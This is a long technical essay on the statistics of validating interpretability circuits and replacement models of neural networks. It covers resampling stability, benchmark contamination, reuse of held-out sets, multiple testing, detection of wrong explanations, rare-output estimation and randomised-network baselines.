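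Guaranteeing a larger radius requires deleting more prompts from each subsample. For the greater-than task, Anani and colleagues report a radius of 50 with a deletion probability of $p=0.99$. If those runs used the 100 training prompts described for each task, the average subsample contained one prompt and 37% would have contained none, so the guarantee depends on how the method handles an empty subsample.

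According to Anani and colleagues, certification needs only 53 to 154 samples for $\tau$ between 0.7 and 0.9. These are random subsamples, not new examples of the task. The calculation assumes that every run gives the same decision and asks how many runs would rule out a true selection rate of $\tau$ or less. With 3,840 components and an overall error limit of 0.1%, it requires

$$\tau^n\le\frac{0.001}{3840}$$

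That takes 43 runs at $\tau=0.7$ and 144 at $\tau=0.9$. The published figures are ten higher, probably because the method uses a separate first batch to guess each component's decision. In the image experiments, all the runs reused the same 50 pictures of each class, so more runs would give more precise selection rates for those pictures but no information about other pictures.

The certified circuits were often much smaller without losing accuracy. On 100 held-out IOI prompts, the certified circuit was right every time with 12.9% of the connections, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30% for the same result. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The image results are harder to interpret because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so one that always predicted that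 class would have scored 100%. Even a stable circuit is not reproducing the full model's behaviour if it correctly labels images that the model gets wrong.

### What to report

A study that presents a circuit should repeat the whole search on at least 100 resamples of the discovery set, or on fresh samples if a rule generates the prompts. Each repetition should include every step that uses the discovery data, such as choosing a threshold. If a full search takes too much compute to repeat that often, even three to five runs on fresh data would reveal severe instability.

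The average Jaccard index between circuits found on different resamples should be reported with the circuit sizes, because large circuits overlap by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a share $s$ of the connections have an expected overlap of about $s/(2-s)$, which is 0.03 when each has 5% of the connections and 0.18 when each has 30%. High overlap doesn't prove that the circuits are good, since a search that ignored the data and always returned the same circuit would score 1.

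A list of how often each connection appears is more informative than a single average. Méloux and colleagues counted connections across 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, varying the data and the search settings together. The search selected 464 connections at least once and 94 in at least 30% of the circuits, but their frequency table lists only four above 80%. Those four are much better candidates for a claim about individual components than the rest of any one circuit. Measuring these frequencies precisely takes many runs. A connection that the search selects half the time has a 50% chance of winning a majority vote over three runs, while 100 runs would measure its selection rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

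A study should measure the faithfulness of every resampled circuit on the same held-out prompts, keeping only the connections that the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did that with the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 points.

Held-out scores help to interpret a low overlap between resampled circuits. If the average overlap is 0.4 but every resampled circuit agrees with the full model on 92% to 94% of held-out prompts, the results support the claim that a circuit of this size reproduces the behaviour, but not that the task depends on the particular connections in the published diagram. If agreement ranges from 60% to 94%, the published circuit may have scored well only because its discovery set happened to be favourable, and the paper should report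 the whole range.

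## What if the held-out data has already been used?

A held-out score is trustworthy only if the held-out prompts had no influence on what it measures. They can leak into a study in several ways. The full model may have been trained on them, which researchers call *contamination*. Someone may have used them to build the replacement model, by training its transcoders or searching for its circuit on them. Or the researchers may have looked at held-out scores before choosing a threshold, a metric or one circuit out of many. Contamination changes the behaviour being explained, while the other leaks make an explanation look more faithful than it is.

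### Has the full model seen the test?

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. Developers usually search for long runs of identical text, which misses items that pose the same problem in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched for these reworded duplicates in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

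Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to test the model for signs that it has seen the data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different Wu from the circuit-discovery study) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of 100 problems, neither model completed any.

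OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used one model to question three others about the benchmark's programming tasks. All three could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead adds more examples from the dataset being checked to the prompt, which usually makes a model more confident on new items and less confident on memorised ones.

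A model that has memorised a question should also do better on the original wording than on a paraphrase. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested this comparison on models with known contamination. The gap was 18.7 points for models trained on the test set, and the method flagged three-quarters of them. It missed every model trained on the paraphrases. It also needs a clean model as a baseline, because even clean models scored about 21 points lower on one benchmark's paraphrases, which were harder than the original questions.

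The smallest gap the method could reliably detect was 3.4 to 5.0 points, depending on the benchmark. With 200 prompts, the smallest detectable gap would be 6.3 points if the model got one version right and the other wrong on 10% of them. Failing to detect a gap on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it.

### How much does exposure raise a score?

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) gave an early estimate. It compared models' scores on the widely used GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned to match it. The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models that dropped could often solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still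 got over half of them right.

A drop like this may partly reflect small differences in difficulty, so later experiments controlled the exposure. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote multiple-choice programming tasks whose answers depended on arbitrary facts that a model could learn only in training. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two versions on opposite halves of the facts and compared their accuracy on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by almost as much when the tasks were reworded.

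Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found much more fragile memorisation. They trained small models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. About 100 copies were enough for near-perfect scores, but rewording the problems or changing the numbers reduced accuracy to almost zero. The two results are compatible because a paraphrase in Singh's tasks left the memorised fact just as useful, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a whole solution and were too small to work one out.

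Exposure to some test items can also raise a model's scores on items it has never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on disguised duplicates of some problems from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. The duplicates made up four in every 10,000 training items, which was the researchers' estimate for real training data. Accuracy on the other MuSR problems rose by 10 to 11 points. Deleting the leaked items from a test set therefore may not remove the leak's effect on scores.

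### Explaining recall instead of reasoning

Contamination doesn't necessarily bias a faithfulness score, because the test compares two models on the same prompts. If the full model recalls an answer and the replacement contains the components that recall it, the two will agree because they produce the answer in the same way. Similarly, contamination hardly affected the order when Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models. The rankings on the original questions and on paraphrases of them had a correlation of 0.997.

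The explanation may then describe how the model recalls answers rather than how it solves the task. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B whose scores had improved after training with rewards unrelated to correct reasoning. When they restored the MLP blocks in layers 18 to 20 to their earlier weights, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. A circuit found on the leaked problems would probably include those layers even if the model doesn't need them for new problems.

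The drop on leaked problems is weaker evidence than it looks. Yan and colleagues classed a problem as leaked if the extra training had turned a wrong answer into a right one, so we would expect undoing part of that training to lower the score. The LiveMathBench result is a useful control, but it probably covers few problems. They report 21% accuracy on all 100 LiveMathBench problems elsewhere, so the 70% most likely comes from a selected subset.

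Recall and reasoning may also share components. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tasks such as four-digit addition, with wrong answers for 5% of the training examples. The models memorised the wrong answers but often still computed the right ones in their middle layers. On a task that required combining two facts, the circuit for new questions appeared to be a subset of the circuit for memorised answers. In a case like that, a circuit found on contaminated prompts would contain the real mechanism plus extra components, but researchers can confirm this only by testing on new prompts.

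### What remains after removing suspect items

If nobody can write new items, researchers can drop the ones the model seems to have memorised. The table shows the result of applying Wu and colleagues' completion test to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and removing every problem the model completed exactly.

| Test set | Problems | Left if the model sees the first 60% | Left if it sees the first 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
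| MATH-500 | 500 | 227 | 171 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 83 | 48 | 37 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 24 | 13 |

With 7% churn and no observed difference in accuracy, all 500 MATH-500 problems would support an equivalence margin of 1.9 points. The remaining 227 would support 2.9 points, and 171 would support 3.3. The 80% version probably removes some clean problems, because the last few words of a problem are often easy to guess. Even on LiveMathBench, Qwen and Llama each completed 5% of the problems when given the first 80% of the text.

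The remaining problems are not a random sample either, because well-known problems are more likely to be memorised and may be easier or have a different style. Drawing new prompts is better for tasks with a generating rule. Wu and colleagues did this with random arithmetic expressions they generated after the model's release.

### Test prompts that shaped the replacement

A circuit scored on the same prompts used to find it can score well by fitting chance features of those prompts. Suppose a search measures the average effect of many connections, none of which has any true effect, and keeps the top 5%. Their measured effects will average 2.1 standard errors above zero, but on new prompts their average effect would be zero.

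This leak can be hard to notice. A study may keep its discovery and held-out prompts separate but compute the averages for mean ablation from the held-out set, or train a transcoder on text that contains the test items. A random split of one benchmark may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but did not rise on a related benchmark. A replacement model trained on task examples could likewise learn the benchmark's style and score well on its unseen half.

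### Choosing the best of fifty circuits

Suppose researchers have 50 circuits that each agree with the full model on 90% of prompts in the long run. They score all 50 on 200 held-out prompts and publish the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the largest of 50 independent normal values is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. By this approximation, the published score would be about 4.8 points too high. The exact binomial calculation gives 4.5 points, because scores this close to 100% have less room to rise than to fall.

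A significance test on the best-scoring circuit would be misleading. Showing at the 5% level that a circuit's agreement is above 90% requires it to match the full model on at least 188 of the 200 prompts. A single circuit with a true rate of 90% has a 3% chance of doing that, but the best of 50 such circuits, if they are independent, has an 80% chance.

In practice all the circuits run on the same prompts and, as in any paired comparison, the errors they share cancel out of the gaps between their scores. If the correlation between two circuits' results on a prompt is $r$, the expected inflation is roughly

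$$e_k\sqrt{1-r}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $e_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ independent standard normal values.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6.

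| Circuits compared | Inflation with independent errors | Inflation with a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 4.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.9 points | 4.3 points |

Variants of one circuit may be more alike than that. If any two of the 50 gave different results on only 2% of prompts, the inflation would be 1.6 points.

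Choosing a metric or threshold after seeing the scores has the same effect, and it is harder to correct because nobody knows how many alternatives the researchers would have considered. For example, the circuit described earlier recovers 96% of the logit difference but gets only 66% of answers right, so researchers who had seen both scores could be tempted to choose logit difference as the metric.

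### When each attempt builds on the last

The calculation above assumes that the 50 circuits were fixed before anyone saw a score. Researchers more often test a circuit, use the result to change something, and test again. Mania and colleagues explain that the possible error then grows much faster with the number of models. For $k$ models fixed in advance, it is of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, but for models that build on earlier scores it can reach order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

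Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each example 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They kept variables whose correlation with the label was large enough, and had the same sign, in both the training and held-out sets, then combined the votes of 500 of them. This classifier was right on over 63% of the held-out examples.

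That held-out set had 10,000 examples. The result depends on the ratio of selected variables to examples, so with 200 examples, ten selected variables would produce the same 63%. About 200 random candidates would be enough to find those ten. A circuit search that uses 200 held-out prompts to decide which connections to keep has far more than 200 candidates.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, *Thresholdout*, puts a program between the researchers and the held-out set:

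1. The researchers submit a model, and the program calculates its average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two are within a threshold of each other, with some random noise added, the program returns only the training score.
3. If they are further apart, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

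The researchers learn almost nothing about the held-out set from most answers, so they cannot fit their next model to it. In the noise experiment, the method prevented the false 63% result.

This method is of little use with 200 prompts. The theorem requires about five million examples to answer 50 queries to within 5 points with 95% confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used a looser threshold of 4 points. But if the discovery and held-out sets each had 200 prompts and the circuit scored 90%, their averages would differ by more than 4 points about 18% of the time by chance. Those false alarms would soon use up the budget. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) notes that worst-case guarantees of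 this type are often no better than simply splitting the data.

Small studies can use a simpler rule based on the same idea. A colleague or a script holds the test set and reports only "pass" or "fail", and the researchers stop at the first pass. Every answer before that is "fail", so the circuits they submit cannot depend on the contents of the test set. They can therefore divide the 5% error rate by the maximum number of attempts, as if they had fixed all the circuits in advance. With 200 prompts and up to 50 attempts, a circuit would have to match the model on at least 193 prompts to show agreement above 90%, compared with 188 for a single attempt.

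### Public benchmarks lasted longer than expected

Thousands of researchers have reused the same public test sets, so the theory would allow severe overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested for this by closely following the original procedures to build new test sets for two image benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and improvements in accuracy on the old test came with larger improvements on the new one. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a similar finding for the competition site Kaggle, where rankings on the public part of the test data were a good guide to rankings on the private part.

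One likely reason is that the models are similar to each other, which should help with circuits too. Another is the size of the test set, which won't help when a circuit is tested on only 200 prompts. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that this is enough to measure 257,397 models, all to within 1 percentage point with 95% probability, if the models are fixed in advance. With 200 prompts, a single circuit's score of 90% has a 95% interval of about 4 points either way.

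A stable ranking also does not establish faithfulness, which concerns the level of agreement. Small test sets have caused concern elsewhere. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that the Ladder, a leaderboard method designed to limit what reported scores reveal about the test data, can still overfit severely when the sample is small.

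### Testing on many tasks

Researchers who test a replacement on 20 tasks may want to report which tasks it handles faithfully. If the true difference were exactly at the margin on every task, 20 independent equivalence tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one false pass. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each task must pass at the 0.25% level. At 80% power per task, each corrected test needs nearly twice as many prompts as an uncorrected one.

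*Holm's procedure* gives the same protection as Bonferroni and is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose five tasks have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.016, 0.030 and 0.200. The first three are below their limits of 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167, but the fourth is above 0.025. Holm's procedure therefore accepts three tasks, while Bonferroni accepts only the first. Singh used Holm's procedure for the four main tests of benchmark exposure, and all four remained significant.

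A claim that the replacement is faithful on *all* 20 tasks needs no correction for multiple testing, because the claim fails if any one test fails. But requiring every test to pass lowers the power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all 20 pass only 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires 98.9% power on each task, which takes about twice as many prompts per task.

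Corrections for multiple testing suit tests that presume a difference. They make a test that presumes faithfulness, like the minimality test described earlier, easier to pass. The usual corrections also assume that the researchers chose the tests before seeing the data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points out that this is often untrue in practice. Adding a task because an early result looked promising breaks that assumption.

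### Splitting the data three ways

The simplest protection is to use separate prompts for discovery, selection and a final test. Kaggle follows the same principle when it splits its test data into a public part for running scores and a private part for the final ranking, as *The Ladder* (2015) describes. The table gives possible set sizes. The discovery set is the size that Rai and colleagues used, and the final test has 80% power at 7% churn if the replacement is truly one point less accurate than the full model.

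| Prompts for | 5-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 600 | 600 |
| Selection | 200 | 200 |
| Final test | 280 | 4,320 |
| Total | 1,080 | 5,120 |

The selection set can be fairly small, because an inaccurate choice gives a somewhat worse circuit but does not bias the final score. Suppose 50 circuits have true agreement rates that average 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best would be about 4.5 points above the average. If the errors were independent, choosing with 200 prompts would find a circuit 3.1 points above the average, and choosing with 50 would find one 1.9 points above it.

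Splitting the data is a bigger problem when the total number of examples is fixed, because it leaves fewer for the final test. With 200 examples, a study might use 100 for discovery, 50 for selection and 50 for the final test. At 7% churn and no observed difference, the narrowest margin the final test could support would be 6.2 points, twice what it would be with all 200.

If the circuit fails the final test and the researchers revise it in response to the score, the test set becomes a selection set. *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017) says that data splitting requires a prohibitive amount of data for analyses with several such steps. Even with new prompts for each attempt, a correction would still be needed, because ten attempts at the 5% level have up to a 40% chance of a false pass. The pass-or-fail rule needs far fewer prompts. With a 5-point margin,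 7% churn and equal accuracy, one attempt needs about 240 prompts, and a single set of about 420 can serve for up to ten attempts.

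## Would the test have exposed a wrong explanation?

Suppose a replacement model agrees with the full model on all 200 prompts in a new, independent sample. This agreement supports the explanation only if a wrong explanation would probably have disagreed with the full model on at least one prompt.

The correct answer in the IOI sentence about Mary and John is "Mary", which is also the first name mentioned, so the wrong explanation "output the first name" gives the right answer. This rule scores 100% on any number of test prompts that all mention Mary first. If half the prompts mention John first instead, the rule fails on that half, and five prompts chosen at random have a 97% chance of exposing it.

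### What a perfect score rules out

If the replacement disagrees with the full model on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

When a test finds no disagreements, 3 divided by the number of prompts approximates the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the true disagreement rate, $p$. The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. With 200 prompts and no disagreements, the true rate could still be 1.5%.

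Solving for $n$ instead gives $n = \ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$. Showing at least 99% agreement takes 299 prompts without a disagreement, and showing at least 99.9% takes 2,995. If there is one disagreement, showing at least 99% takes 473 prompts, and if there are two, it takes 628.

The same formula gives the chance that a wrong explanation gets through a test unnoticed.

| Share of prompts on which it errs | 50 prompts | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
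|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

A perfect score on 200 prompts is about seven times as likely from an explanation that is always right as from one that errs on 1% of prompts, but only 1.2 times as likely as from one that errs on 0.1%. The score is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation is always right rather than wrong on 0.1% of prompts.

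Good replacements can also fail such a strict test. One with a true agreement rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of matching the model on all 299 prompts. Even the full model would have only a 2% chance of matching itself on all 299 at the 1.3% noise floor that Kübler and colleagues measured.

### Average and worst-case claims

Agreement on 99% of prompts is an average over the task distribution. The other 1% may have nothing in common, or they may all share a feature that makes the replacement fail every time. Suppose a circuit fails whenever both names in the sentence are rare, which happens on 0.1% of prompts. A test of 299 prompts would include no such prompt 74% of the time. The circuit would fail on most prompts in a setting where most prompts used two of these names.

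*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) gives several reasons to care about failures this rare. A model that answers enough queries will eventually produce them, attackers can search for inputs that cause them, and in some applications even one is unacceptable.

A random sample cannot establish that the replacement agrees with the model on every input of some type. That worst-case claim requires a proof or, if the template allows few enough inputs, a test of every one. If researchers suspect that a particular feature causes trouble, they can generate prompts that have it. For example, if they tested 59 prompts that each contain two rare names and found no disagreements, they could show at least 95% agreement on prompts of that kind. Random sampling would take about 59,000 prompts to produce 59 of them.

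### Wrong explanations planted on purpose

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested whether measures of explanation quality can distinguish right explanations from wrong ones. They used ten systems with known correct explanations, including a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, an old computer chip and a network compiled with Tracr. They then produced wrong explanations by altering the explanation, the system or the mapping between them.

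Their own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, works as follows:

1. Choose an intervention at random, such as setting one variable in the explanation to a particular value.
2. Make the corresponding change inside the real system.
3. Run both and measure how far apart the results are.
4. In some of the trials, also overwrite the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the explanation is right, this should make no difference.
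5. Average the gaps over all the interventions.

Six of the experiments used wrong explanations that either looked identical to the right one in ordinary operation or failed only under particular interventions. The causal abstraction error detected all six, but none of the measures that compare ordinary outputs did. Those measures could not have detected a wrong explanation with identical outputs, however many examples were used. A measure developed for neural networks, which copies internal values from one input to another and checks the effect on the output, detected only two.

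With 30 interventions, the causal abstraction error separated right from wrong explanations almost every time for most systems. It needed more for the gas, whose simulation is noisy. In an experiment where a supposedly irrelevant variable affected the result, versions of the measure without step 4 never detected the error, regardless of the number of interventions.

Thirty trials is not a safe sample size for explanations in general. By the 3/n rule, 30 trials reliably catch errors that show up in at least 10% of trials, so most of the planted errors were probably common or large. An error that shows up in 1% of trials has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the 30. The experiment also compared scores for a wrong explanation with scores for one known to be right, and a researcher with a new circuit has no known-correct explanation to compare against.

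Méloux and colleagues then varied how rare an error was. They compiled networks that rank the tokens in a sequence by size, for sequences of 2 to 15 tokens. The wrong explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest, ranking it highest instead of lowest. In a random sequence of $\ell$ different tokens, this happens with probability $1/\ell$. They calculated that detecting the error with 95% power takes about $2.5\,\ell$ interventions, and the number they measured grew almost linearly with $\ell$.

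The 3/n rule gives nearly the same answer. With $p=1/\ell$, it takes about $3\,\ell$ trials to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one sequence that reveals the error. The exact number is lower, especially for short sequences. It is 4.3 trials for two tokens, or 2.2 per token, and 43.4 for 15 tokens, or 2.9 per token. The factor of 2.5 is a reasonable average for the lengths they tested, but would be too low for much longer ones. They conclude that the number of trials needed to detect an error depends mainly on how rare the error is, not on the depth or width of the network.

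In this experiment, one sequence on which the explanation and the network disagree is enough to expose a wrong explanation, because the right one matches the network perfectly. Replacement models of real networks seldom match perfectly, so a single disagreement is not enough for them. Suppose a replacement would disagree with the network on 2% of prompts even if the explanation were right, and a mistaken step raises the rate to 3%. Researchers would need about 1,400 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 2%. If the mistaken step were the only source of disagreement, and so caused it on 1% of prompts, 161 prompts would give an 80% chance of seeing at least one disagreement.

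### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some events are too rare for any of these sample sizes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event of probability $\mu$ occurs on average once in $1/\mu$ ordinary runs. To rule out a rate above one in a billion, a test would need three billion runs without the event.

Wu and Hilton studied how to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the event in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The event was that a small language model, given a random input of some type, would pick one particular token as its most probable next token. Two of their methods use *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from an altered distribution $q$ in which the event is common, then weight each input by how much less likely it is under the real distribution $p$:

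$$P(\text{event})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{event}\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

If an event has a probability of one in a million under $p$ and happens half the time under $q$, the inputs that cause it have an average weight of two in a million. A few hundred samples may then be enough, provided $q$ covers all the ways the event can happen.

Another of their methods splits each of the network's internal activation vectors into the part that points towards the target token and the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones. In two sets of results, the importance-sampling methods had the lowest average error, at most about half that of guessing one constant probability.

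Both approaches have weaknesses, according to Parulekar and Liu. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the event, so its estimate is zero. Recombining activations avoids zeros but treats the two parts as independent, which tends to make the estimates too high. Their alternative, *multilevel splitting*, reaches the rare event in stages. If $s$ measures how close an activation comes to producing the target token, and $\tau$ is the level at which it does, then

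$$P(s\ge\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

where the thresholds $L_k$ rise from minus infinity to $\tau$. At each stage the method discards the activations below the next threshold, copies the survivors and moves the copies slightly at random. Nine stages that each keep 10% reach an event with a probability of one in a billion, although no single stage has to estimate anything rarer than one in ten.

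The tests used models with one, two and four layers, and probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When errors in both directions counted about equally, splitting did better than recombining activations in two of the models and about as well in the third. When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, recombining could do better because it tends to overestimate. It could therefore be the better choice for a safety audit.

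Recent work applies similar ideas to whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, drawing samples from a version of the model steered towards the harmful behaviour. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model. They use its internal representations to repeatedly shift effort towards partly written responses that look likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates probability densities orders of magnitude below what direct sampling can measure. It finds that the distributions are far from normal, so a normal curve fitted to ordinary outputs would predict extreme ones poorly.

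In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead. They estimate the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour on each query in an evaluation set. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as the set grows, and they use the highest values to forecast the worst case in a much larger set of queries.

These papers estimate how often a single model produces some rare output. In principle, the same methods could estimate how often a full model and its replacement disagree, when disagreements are rare. For example, researchers could measure how far, in logits, each of the replacement's answers is from changing, and search for prompts where that distance is small.

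Splitting and extrapolation both depend on near misses, though, and the planted error in the ranking network produces none. The wrong explanation is exactly right on every sequence that does not start with the smallest token, so those sequences contain no trace of the error to extrapolate from.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict which emotional situation the photograph showed. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

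*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its first example is a copy of BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The network has learned nothing, yet several of its internal signals on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

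A correction for multiple testing should remove the correlations, as the paper acknowledges, but not the probe's success. Even the random layers of an untrained network pass on some information about which words the sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" reveal the sentiment. Random guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for the probe.

The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomised networks and see how often it does as well as on the real one. If $c$ of $B$ randomised networks score at least as high, the p-value is

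$$\hat p=\frac{1+c}{B+1}$$

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real network as one of the draws and keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the stated level for any $B$. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 randomised networks are enough to get below 5%.

The paper applied this to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each:

- **Sentiment:** every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the same layer in the randomised networks.
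- **Parts of speech:** only the middle layers beat the randomised networks. The other layers do contain the information, but much of it is already present in the input.
- **Geography:** a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. It explained about 45% of the variance using the input representations alone, and about 38% after they had passed through randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones.

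For the geography task, the researchers kept the trained input representations and randomised only the layers after them, to isolate what those layers add. Randomising everything would have tested whether training matters at all, a much easier test to pass. The paper lists several other baselines, such as partly trained networks and shuffled labels, and recommends that researchers state which one they used. It also calls the correction of dead-salmon errors a low bar.

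### A hundred random circuits

Shi and colleagues use a different baseline, in which they randomise the circuit and leave the network unchanged. A faithfulness score means little without a comparison, so their *sufficiency test* checks whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. Unlike in their idealised tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit falls short of this, so a pass is positive evidence for the circuit.

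The test measures the faithfulness of 100 random circuits on the task and counts how many are less faithful than the candidate circuit. Each random circuit is built by adding random paths from the network's input to its output until it has the required number of connections.

If the candidate beats 90% of random circuits, the chance of 29 wins in a row is $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%, so 29 straight wins are enough to pass. This is the zero-failure rule applied to random circuits instead of prompts. With 100 draws, the candidate needs 96 wins, because one that beats 90% of random circuits would win 95 or more draws 5.8% of the time. The table shows the benefit of using more draws.

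| Random circuits | Wins needed | Chance of passing if it truly beats 95% | Chance of passing if it truly beats 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 50 | 49 | 28% | 91% |
| 100 | 96 | 44% | 99.7% |

Shi and colleagues repeated the test with random circuits of different sizes, because a random circuit that includes more of the network is harder to beat. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the connections.

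That does not make the IOI circuit three times as good, because a large random circuit may contain the whole candidate and should then be about as faithful. The induction and docstring circuits are small, so a random circuit is more likely to include all of either one. If each connection were included independently with 90% probability, a random circuit would contain a given set of ten connections 35% of the time, but a given set of 50 only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest lowering the 90% requirement when many of the random circuits contain the candidate.

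They also reversed the test by removing the candidate from the network and checking whether this did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. It did for three of the four circuits, all but docstring. But when they filled in the missing values from an altered prompt, removing the IOI or greater-than candidate did more damage than removing the entire network. This did not happen when they used zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

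### Two sample sizes

The sufficiency test for the induction circuit uses two samples, 100 random circuits and 40 task examples. Comparing the candidate with the random circuits gives its rank only on those 40 examples. If the examples happen to suit the candidate, it may beat nearly all the random circuits for that reason, and drawing another thousand circuits would only confirm its rank on the same examples.

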